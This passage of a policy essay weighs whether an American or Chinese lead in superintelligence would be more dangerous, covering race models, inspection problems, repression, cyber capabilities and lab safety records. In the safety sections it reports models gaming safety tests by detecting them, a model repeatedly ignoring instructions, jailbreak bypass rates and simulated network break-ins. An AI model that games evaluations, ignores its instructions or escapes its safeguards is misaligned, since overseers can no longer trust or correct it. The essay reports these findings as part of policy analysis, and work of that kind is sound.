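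Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that advantages in AI may compound, so that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. They answer that, in that case, a small step ahead of an equal rival is worth the least, and that the rival can match it. This answer seems inadequate. If a small lead grows into a large one, the first step is valuable because it leads to the later ones, and a government that believed this would be very reluctant to let its rival take that step.

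Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the most recent of these arguments in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). The three risks are that America loses the race, that the race leads to war, and that people lose control of superintelligence. Rendall et al. are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that one country would attack another's AI projects, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over data centres that look harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

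Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner, who argued that a healthy lead would let America slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. The Armstrong model partly supports him, since a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American government would have to want to use its lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. This objection would be much weaker under a president who took the danger seriously. The more general problem with Aschenbrenner's plan is that nobody has yet shown how America can get a large lead without neglecting safety along the way.

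Their own case depends heavily on the claim that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence, so American restraint could still prevent a race. The claim about China matches the evidence up to the spring of 2026, but if Beijing has changed its mind since then, a race may already be under way, and America would have to persuade China to leave it.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

Any agreement to hold back raises the problem of cheating. Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare when weapons cost so much. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat that country. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that inspection is hardest when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and when a country uses the technology widely. Katzke and Futerman accept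 that both conditions apply to AI in general.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be different because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and it would stand apart from ordinary business. The data centres would still be visible, but events in 2026 have made the separation harder to believe. The acceleration that METR measured took place inside a company that sells its models to the public, so the same staff and the same kinds of chips could serve customers one day and build a much stronger successor the next. Satellite images wouldn't show which of these the computers were doing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely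 available hardware.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that each side would need to see only the other's best models, and they point to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces. They admit that these checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Capabilities are also harder to measure than warheads are to count. In 2026, testers who had a Chinese model's weights still disagreed by months about how advanced it was.

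The stag hunt allows for some of this uncertainty. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one in eight chance that its rival will too, and imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. They couldn't provide enough if the reward for cheating were larger. The people who most fear what China would do with a decisive advantage would therefore demand the strictest inspections, which both governments are least likely to allow.

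Rendall and colleagues recommend giving away safety research, a step that needs no inspections. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have harmed Americans too. Sharing methods for keeping AI under control is less straightforward, since a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product and a better weapon. In the race model, though, anything that raises s(China) without lowering s(US) benefits the United States as long as e is below 1.

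## The case that a Chinese lead would be worse

Someone might think a Chinese lead in AI would be worse than an American one because they fear what the Chinese government would do with it, which is a reason for high enmity in the race model. Someone else might care little about the government but believe that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, or that a Chinese lead would frighten American labs into taking fewer. Different evidence supports each fear, so a person can hold one without the others. Anthropic holds nearly all of them, and its May 2026 paper makes the case most fully.

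### Repression

Rulers can't watch or arrest everybody themselves. They need police, censors, informers and soldiers, any of whom may take a bribe, warn a neighbour or refuse an order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, but a government that depends on people can never be sure that enough of them will obey. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may end this dependence, because software could do the surveillance and much of the enforcement. A dictatorship with such software might be impossible to overthrow from within.

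The Chinese government already uses weaker AI for this purpose. Anthropic says security agencies in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live, combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring on a scale that human officers couldn't manage alone. It adds that China has exported such tools to other autocrats, who use them to stifle dissent. Language models have since extended the system. AllMind's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* summarises a report by the think tank ASPI that documents their use in censorship, policing, courts and prisons, and in monitoring minority languages. Political control also affects how Chinese companies build the models. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, describes political requirements in China's technical standards for generative AI.

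One objection is that the main victims of AI-enabled repression in China are Chinese citizens, and an American lead doesn't free them. Amodei himself has written that they are the people most likely to suffer from it. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, which suggests that the controls are aimed mostly at Chinese readers.

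Repression also doesn't require the best model in the world. The system in Xinjiang predates today's frontier models, and China's security services can use whatever Chinese labs build a few months after the Americans. If each of China's 1.4 billion people produced 10,000 tokens of messages and conversation a day, reading all of it would take 14 trillion tokens a day, about a third of what Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, already handles. Recording the conversations would be harder, and analysing video would take far more computing power, but a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the government from reading what people write.

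Anthropic replies that a Chinese lead would strengthen repression around the world, because China would export better tools and set the rules for using them. This is a better argument against Chinese dominance of foreign markets than against a Chinese lead in models, since a foreign police force could also manage with a system that is months out of date.

A more convincing reply is that American companies have more freedom to refuse their military. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It is hard to imagine a Chinese lab publicly refusing the Chinese army and staying in business. But the American government did ask for unrestricted use, and it can ask other companies. So the case for an American lead depends partly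 on how well American courts, companies and voters keep limiting what their own government does with AI.

### Military power

Americans have a more direct interest in the military argument, because they could be the targets. Its premise is that the Chinese state would quickly get whatever a Chinese lab built. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China's doctrine of "military-civil fusion" channels commercial AI into military and intelligence use. The Chinese military's purchases of DeepSeek models fit that description. American officials have also accused Alibaba and Z.ai of military ties, which both companies deny.

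Chhabra also put China's manufacturing and defence industrial base at more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times as large. If he is right, a lead in AI models would help the United States make up for a weakness in production, but would add to an advantage China already has.

Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model from April 2026, which the Communist Party could have used against American infrastructure if a Chinese lab had built it first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks for them, for as little as $50 a run.

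The damage from a Chinese head start would depend partly on how long it lasted. The American one was fairly short. In CAISI's test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21%. In August Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3 on the same test (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). CAISI and Z.ai ran the test separately, so the scores may not be exactly comparable, but a Chinese lab seems to have got close to Mythos Preview in about four months. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5, which scored 78% according to Z.ai.

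A four-month lead could still be enough to do lasting harm. An intruder in a power company's network can leave a hidden way back in that may still work after the company fixes the original flaw. A defender who gets the same model four months later has to find the intruder as well as fix the software. This is the best reason to think that a small Chinese lead would be dangerous even if no lead in AI can be decisive.

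People in Beijing could make the same argument equally well about an American lead. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, wrote after Mythos Preview that his side was "still sharpening our swords" while the other had mounted a Gatling gun. An American company had built a system that could break into Chinese infrastructure, and the company had chosen which organisations could use it. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look to its rival like preparation for an attack.

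An American can accept that and still prefer that the United States have the advantage. Someone judging for the world as a whole needs a further premise, that China would use its advantage more aggressively than the United States would. Critics of Amodei point out that China being an autocracy doesn't establish this, because autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, not whether it attacks others. The American record isn't clean either. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised Anthropic over a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. People in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and may try to take by force, have good reason to fear a Chinese lead more, while people in Iran may fear an American lead more.

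### Safety practice

Even someone who trusted both governments equally might prefer an American lead if American labs were more careful. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations. None had published tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Chinese companies do no better in a more recent count. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine results were available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests that they kept private. The count also gives an obscure model from 2021 as much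 weight as the latest Kimi, and a fair comparison with American companies would need the same count for them.

In the best-known test, published on September 30, 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, running DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines. Part of the test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's training to refuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that with the jailbreak, R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

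By the summer of 2026, at least one Chinese lab had done much better. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking, and then tried the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without the overtly malicious wording, it never refused. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

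The American models in that test had their developers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2's only safeguard was its training. This is a realistic comparison for a criminal choosing between a Claude subscription and downloaded weights. But the result partly reflects the decision to publish weights, which Amazon and Mistral also made, rather than how carefully each lab trained its model.

Two Chinese labs have since changed how they release models. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen its safeguards. It also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. In its description of *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai admitted that the model's hacking ability had grown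 faster than it expected.

In a joint test in July, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The method suits open models because users can remove a refusal more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. But the reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

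Neither company solved the problem. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage cyberattacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model.

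AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Chinese institutions outside the companies are doing more. The same article describes a detailed framework for managing the most serious risks, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published with Concordia AI. In February 2026, a think tank under China's industry ministry added such risks to its standard safety tests, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

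This evidence is mostly about misuse. Whether the developer can keep control of its system matters more to the question of who should build the first superintelligence. A lab could train a model to refuse to help any criminal and still lose control of its successor. In the autumn tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, but American agents have done worse, as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident showed. Concordia AI found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to a headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

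The AI Safety Index is the most direct comparison of how labs prepare for that danger. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on six subjects, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. One subject, "existential safety", covers a company's plans for controlling far more powerful AI and its research on how to do so.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
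| Anthropic | United States | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

These are experts' opinions, given before Z.ai and Moonshot changed their releases. They support preferring Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to any Chinese lab, but they give little support for preferring American labs in general, because xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. Even the best American grade for existential safety is a D+, so the advantage is the difference between poor preparation and almost none.

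Chinese labs might also behave better if they led. A follower releases models whose dangers others have already explored, and it has less money and staff for safety work. Z.ai delayed a release for the first time when its model approached the abilities of Mythos, which suggests that caution grows with capability. But a follower can copy the leader's safety methods. A leading Chinese lab would have to invent methods for models that nobody else had built, and it has little record of doing so.

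Better tests might not settle the matter, because models are learning to recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly American levels within months. A model from either country may behave better when it detects a test than it would in ordinary use.

The fear of misuse is also in tension with the fear of the Chinese state. If a leading Chinese lab published its model's weights, criminals everywhere could use them, but so could American defenders, and the Chinese army would have no monopoly. If the lab kept the model private, the army might have that monopoly, but criminals would find the model harder to use. A delayed release could carry some of both risks. The Chinese government could in principle have used GLM-5.3 before the public did, during the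 two weeks Z.ai spent checking it, although nobody has shown that it did.

### Moral progress

Some people judge the contest by its effect on the very distant future, because whoever leads in superintelligence might control that future, perhaps including the settlement of space. Unusually, they don't assume that life under the Chinese Communist Party would be miserable. A party that could never lose power might have less reason to punish harmless dissent. Superintelligence might also run a planned economy well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign, which caused a famine. Most people in such a future could be quite well off.

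One argument is that if the Chinese Communist Party's control became permanent, people would miss most of what the future could offer, because moral progress might stop roughly where it was when the party won. Over the last few centuries, people have come to take seriously the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to some extent, animals. Few people in 1700 would have predicted all these changes, so there are probably more to come. New moral ideas usually start with an unpopular minority, which needs the freedom to argue and a society that can change its mind, and one-party rule denies it both. Advocates of this view often cite Taiwan to show that they object to a system of government and not to Chinese culture.

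The argument depends heavily on small probabilities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a comfortable but stagnant future is worth 10 and an excellent one is worth 1,000. If an American lead gives a 5% chance of the excellent future and otherwise leads to the stagnant one, its expected value is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 10, or 59.5. If a Chinese lead gives a 1% chance, its expected value is 19.9. An American lead is then worth about three times as much, although both would most likely end in the same stagnant future. Someone who puts both chances at 1% should be indifferent between the two.

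Critics have attacked both halves of the comparison. Entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, so the picture of a comfortable Chinese future may be too optimistic, which would strengthen the case for an American lead. Other objections weaken that case. The West also has traditions that could make the future terrible, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment, and its factory farms show that its moral concern for animals is limited. Liberal democracy in America might not survive superintelligence, because a few people could end up in control of the AI, or groups could break away into isolated communities where outsiders couldn't stop them from abusing their members.

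The most serious objection is to the assumption that an American victory would preserve open debate. A decisive advantage that would let China freeze its values would also let a small group of Americans freeze theirs. If no lead is decisive, neither country could freeze its values, and the argument loses most of its force. The argument is best read as a case against anyone having permanent control, with the added judgment that the Chinese Communist Party would be more likely to want such control and to keep it.

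### A narrow lead

A Chinese lead would also probably be narrow, because China has far fewer chips than the United States, and a narrow lead would make both countries hurry. This argument doesn't depend on China's values or safety practices. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, that if the two countries are level at every stage, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going. He said American politicians could also reject any safety law by arguing that China would jump ahead.

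There is some evidence that close competition weakens safety commitments. The AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. But these companies also compete with one another, so competition with China can't fully explain the weaker pledges.

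The argument is awkward for people who use it to defend the American lead, because that lead is also narrow. If a three-month gap makes everyone careless, everyone is careless already, and the gap would be the same if China were ahead. The argument supports a wide lead, and it supports an American one only because China lacks the chips to build a wide lead of its own.

A Chinese lead of three months might still be more dangerous than an American one, because the United States seems less likely than China to accept second place calmly. As of the spring of 2026, China had been behind for years without starting a crash programme. A congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project while the United States was still ahead, and a clear Chinese lead would give that proposal many more supporters. Part of the extra danger would then come from the American response, which American leaders can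 influence.

A Chinese lead might be safer in one respect. If the Chinese state took AI seriously enough to win, it might first merge the country's labs into a single project. Chinese companies would then stop racing one another, and in the race model, fewer teams mean more caution. But pressure from a close American rival would probably outweigh this effect.

### Amodei's entente strategy

In 2024, Amodei responded to several of these fears by proposing an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly and deny its rivals the best chips. The coalition would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until even they would do better to give up the contest than to face a stronger alliance alone.

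Under the plan, the United States would use its lead to press for political change in China, which answers the objection that an American lead does nothing for Chinese citizens. But the lead would have to be very large. A nuclear-armed government that puts its own survival first won't accept reforms that threaten its power in exchange for medicines and economic growth, unless it believes that refusing would be even more dangerous.

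By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei put more weight on using the lead for safety work. If America were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. He called the argument that American safety laws would let China jump ahead "absolutely correct", and saw export controls as the solution, since they widen the lead without making American labs rush. He was sceptical about cooperation with Beijing, though he thought it worth trying even if it made things only 10% safer. He said that nobody had strong enough evidence of danger to make two superpowers stop, and told advocates of a pause to find it.

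Anthropic's May 2026 paper kept the coalition and the chip controls but dropped political reform in China from the stated bargain. In September, Amodei called on American companies to slow down. By then, the acceleration of AI research and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident had provided some of the evidence he had asked for.

He had moved from building quickly to slowing down, and from doubting that America could risk safety rules to asking for them. He hadn't changed his mind about who should be ahead, and the lead he needed hadn't appeared. In 2025 he imagined spending a quarter of a two-year lead on safety. A quarter of the three-month lead Raschka measured in December 2026 is about three weeks.

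## The case that a Chinese lead would be no worse, or better

People who aren't worried about a Chinese lead in AI can have different reasons. Some think nobody can control superintelligence, so it makes no difference who builds it. Some think governments could control it, but that Washington and Beijing would be about equally dangerous owners. Others think a Chinese lead would be safer, because the Communist Party would be quicker to stop a project that was getting out of control. Any one of these claims could be true if the other two were false, though people often switch between them in a single argument.

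The race model's payoffs help to separate the claims. That model counted a safe American victory as worth the full 1 to Americans. Suppose they also distrust their own government, so that a safe American victory is worth only 1 − d. A Chinese victory is then better for them if

s(China) × (1 − e) > s(US) × (1 − d).

Someone who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable puts both chances of safety, s(China) and s(US), close to zero. Someone who considers the two governments equally dangerous sets d equal to e, so only the chances of safety matter. Someone who trusts the party to be cautious puts s(China) above s(US).

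Even a little distrust of Washington (d) changes the result. If e is 0.3 and an American AI would be safe with probability 0.8, then when d is 0, a Chinese victory cannot be preferable, however cautious China is. If d rises to 0.2, a Chinese victory is preferable if the Chinese AI would be safe with probability 0.92.

### If nobody can control it

Max Tegmark argues that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. If he is right, a Chinese superintelligence wouldn't serve the Chinese government, and the danger to Americans would come from the system itself rather than from China's control of it.

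The argument is sound for systems that nobody could control, but few people are certain that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Suppose either country would have a 5% chance of keeping control, e is 0.5 and d is 0. An American victory is then worth 0.05 and a Chinese one 0.025. The American victory is still twice as good, but the difference is only 0.025, compared with 0.4 if both chances were 80%. A Chinese project with a 10% chance of keeping control would be as good for Americans as an American project with a 5% chance. A pessimist should therefore care less about who wins than about improving the odds of control, even by a few percentage points.

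Some people also doubt that two uncontrolled AIs would be equally bad. They suspect that Chinese labs teach their models to deceive by training them to hide politically sensitive facts. So far this is a guess. American labs also train their models to avoid some answers, and a model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen protests withholds information, which takes less skill than inventing a convincing lie.

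Even a complete pessimist has a reason to care who leads before anyone builds such a system. The leading country has the most influence over how fast the technology moves, and it would be the first to have to decide whether to stop. If only one of the two governments would stop, that difference would matter more than any other.

### A party that wants brakes

The argument that China would be more likely to stop draws heavily on Victor Shih, a political scientist who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego. He made it in a 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, citing a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership. Ding handles science and cybersecurity, so he would probably oversee a large state AI project.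 In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China must invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing what the brakes are. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* also reports that one of the top seven officials warned at Davos of unrestrained AI competition.

Shih thinks the party fears that someone, abroad or in its own ranks, will use AI to take its power away. He expects it to put people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, whose job is to stop the system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut the system down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

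Some argue that a Chinese lead would be preferable because the Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rivals and so won't tolerate a machine that could become one. They say American officials, by contrast, dislike interfering in private business and might act only after a public scandal. The argument gets stronger the more one believes that the party's leaders care only about staying in power.

When Patel asked what would make the team at DeepSeek act, Shih's first example was an AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could control it. A team that can stop a model for that reason could also stop it for the better reason that it was dangerous, but the team would have to notice the danger first. A system slipping out of human control might never write a forbidden word, so people trained to look for such words would see nothing wrong.

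### Checking the evidence for Chinese caution

People who make this argument point out that China has protected workers from replacement by AI, turned away American chips, supervised its labs closely and invested far less than the United States.

The best-known labour case comes from Hangzhou. A technology company paid a man surnamed Zhou 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640) to check the output of language models, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), a page on the city's government website. When AI took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation. The court decided that adopting AI wasn't such a change and that the pay cut made the offer unreasonable.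 OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the court also noted the company wasn't downsizing or in difficulty.

A Beijing arbitration panel had already reached a similar result for a map-data collector whose employer switched to automated collection in early 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The panel reasoned that the employer had chosen to adopt AI and couldn't make its worker bear the risk.

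These rulings apply ordinary labour law, and they make replacing workers more expensive without forbidding it. Zhou's employer had offered him 311,695 yuan, about a year's pay. Even if it had to pay twice that, it would recover the money in saved salary in a little over two years, leaving aside the cost of the AI. Meanwhile, the leadership is pushing companies to use more AI, as Pak (2026) reports in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*. The rulings suggest that officials worry about unemployment in a weak economy, but they don't stop a lab from training a more powerful model.

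Beijing refused Nvidia's H200 chips to become independent of American suppliers, so the refusal is weak evidence that it worries about dangerous AI. According to an account cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running finished ones. A government worried about dangerous new models would do the opposite, because training produces them. Three Chinese companies have also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow.

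The policy slowed Chinese labs, whatever its motive. But a policy meant to help Huawei will end once Huawei can make enough good chips.

State oversight of Chinese AI labs is extensive and growing. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the spouses and children of some AI executives now need Beijing's permission to travel abroad. It also says the government made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, and that the internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude. In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

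So Beijing can clearly interfere in a lab when it wants to, but these measures are meant to keep technology, data and skilled people in China. The evidence that officials would interfere to prevent a loss of control is mixed. In 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about the same danger in a framework from China's most influential AI standards body. New safety tests from the industry ministry's think tank also cover loss of control, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

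Other documents give the danger less weight. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to arise soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law created no legal requirements, and that guidelines for AI emergencies mention the most serious risks only briefly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that regulators still concentrate on information security and political content, and that the leading labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Several people told its researchers that American chip restrictions leave the labs with less computing power for safety testing, so the restrictions may make Chinese labs less careful as well as slower.

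The investment figures are correct. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out China's government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Even if those funds had spent the whole $184 billion in 2025, the Chinese total would have been about $196 billion, still well below the American one. The figures also leave out what companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own profits.

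China spends less, but the shortage of chips could explain that just as well as caution could. Chinese private investment still grew by 32% in 2025. In October 2026, DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion, more than all Chinese AI companies together raised from private investors in 2025. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) names Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the investors. Shih himself expected the party to invest heavily in AI and help DeepSeek find chips.

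### Whether anyone would pull the plug

The party's past behaviour is better evidence that it would stop an industry if it felt threatened. It cracked down on China's technology companies in 2021, and Shih says it killed the land market a year later, although local governments depended on that market for money. It also kept its COVID lockdowns long after other countries had ended theirs. American governments rarely do anything comparable to a profitable industry.

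But Shih and his colleagues found that during the pandemic, Chinese leaders knew from their own experts that foreign mRNA vaccines were better, yet allowed only domestic ones to protect Chinese manufacturers. Shih concludes that the party will usually accept deaths and slower growth rather than lose some of its power. The party would probably stop an AI that threatened it, but might keep running one that endangered everyone else. It could also see a superintelligence project as its best chance of beating the United States, which Shih says is very important to Xi personally. In that case, fear of losing power could lead it to continue the project.

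The leaders would also need to hear the truth. When Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new virus at the end of 2019, the police reprimanded him. Patel mentioned reports that in 2024 Xi asked why China had so few new billion-dollar technology companies, which made people wonder whether anyone had told him about the effects of the 2021 crackdown. Shih is less pessimistic, saying that Chinese leaders meet experts constantly and that professors who lecture to the Politburo don't know beforehand what Xi will ask. But he adds that interest groups bring in experts who support their position, and an AI lab could do the same.

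A Chinese engineer who discovered that a model was deceiving its developers would have to report it privately to the authorities and hope they wanted to know. An American engineer could also go to Congress or a newspaper, and California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report serious dangers. In an online debate started by the forum user DMMF, a participant who had taught at a Chinese university thought people there were free to discuss the dangers of AI. Another asked where in China the party's own use of AI was publicly discussed. Both could have a point, since warning about AI in general is much safer than accusing a project the party supports.

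The United States can't be relied on to slow down either. Trump has repeatedly argued against new rules. But his administration restricted the use of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and in September the heads of leading American labs asked for a slower pace. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that in both countries the people who know how to test advanced models often lack the authority to act, while those with the authority lack the knowledge. Beijing would probably be quicker to stop a project once its leaders were convinced that it was dangerous, but slower to become convinced. Whether that makes s(China) higher or lower than s(US) depends on how much warning there is.

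### One project instead of several

The party could also merge China's labs so that they stopped racing one another. In the race model, if three American and three Chinese labs compete, µ and e are both 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 83%. If China merges its labs, four teams remain and the chance falls to 75%. If the United States does the same, two remain and it falls to 50%.

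Merging one country's labs achieves little while the other country's labs keep racing. China would gain the full benefit only if it were so far ahead that American labs no longer mattered, and its shortage of chips makes that unlikely for now. The United States could also merge its labs, as a Manhattan Project for AI might require, so central control isn't an advantage unique to China.

Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are still separate and compete with each other, and several agencies share responsibility for supervising them. Shih thought that unless Xi put one person in charge, a huge state effort would need several senior officials to cooperate, because different people control investment, energy and cybersecurity.

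One objection to central control is that whoever can stop the only project can also decide how to use it. Competing labs give a country several groups who can refuse an order, expose a rival's mistake or offer the public something different. A single project lacks these checks, and if its staff overlook a technical error, there might be no one else to catch it.

In China, the danger would be greatest when Xi dies or becomes too ill to rule. Shih says there is no succession plan, and he expects the struggle to be more brutal than the one after Mao's death in 1976, because today's leaders have less reason to trust one another. Control of a superintelligence project would be the main prize in that struggle, and anyone who paused the project for safety would give up a weapon that a rival might seize.

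### Who could restrain the owner

One argument holds that Washington and Beijing would be equally dangerous owners of a controllable superintelligence, regardless of which is more careful. The American owner would be a particular president or company rather than "America", and people who reach such positions tend to like power. If software replaced police officers and soldiers who might disobey orders, as Anthropic fears, it would serve an American president as well as it would serve Xi.

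For now, the two leaders face very different limits. Shih says Xi makes most important decisions in small committees, where nearly all the other members rank below him and none would dare contradict him. A Politburo member who stalls risks being purged. An American president can lose a vote in Congress, a case in court or an election, and has to leave after two terms, whereas Xi had China's presidential term limit abolished in 2018. Shih thinks Xi is probably better prepared on policy than America's current leaders, but as Patel replied, the American system is at least supposed to survive a bad leader.

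These limits may not last if AI becomes powerful enough. Courts need officials who carry out their rulings, and an election removes a president only if the people with weapons accept the result. A court case can take years, while a president who gained control of a powerful enough AI system in 2027 could hold it until January 2029 without facing another presidential election. American judges and legislators can decide who may control such a system and for what, but they would have to do so before anyone has overwhelming power. That is still an advantage over China, where no court or legislature could do this against the party's wishes.

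The comparison looks different to foreigners because they can't vote in American elections. People who live far from both countries have had much more reason to fear American weapons than Chinese ones. China hasn't fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has since invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, and has bombed many other countries.

The usual reply is that China has been peaceful because it was weak. A participant in the debate that DMMF started called China's talk of restraint "sour grapes", meaning that China was giving up what it couldn't get anyway. Shih's view of Taiwan partly supports this. He thinks Xi isn't reckless and would already have invaded if he wanted the island whatever the consequences. But he also thinks events can change how confident Xi would need to be before invading. Russia's failure in Ukraine probably raised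 that threshold, and a clear military lead in AI could lower it.

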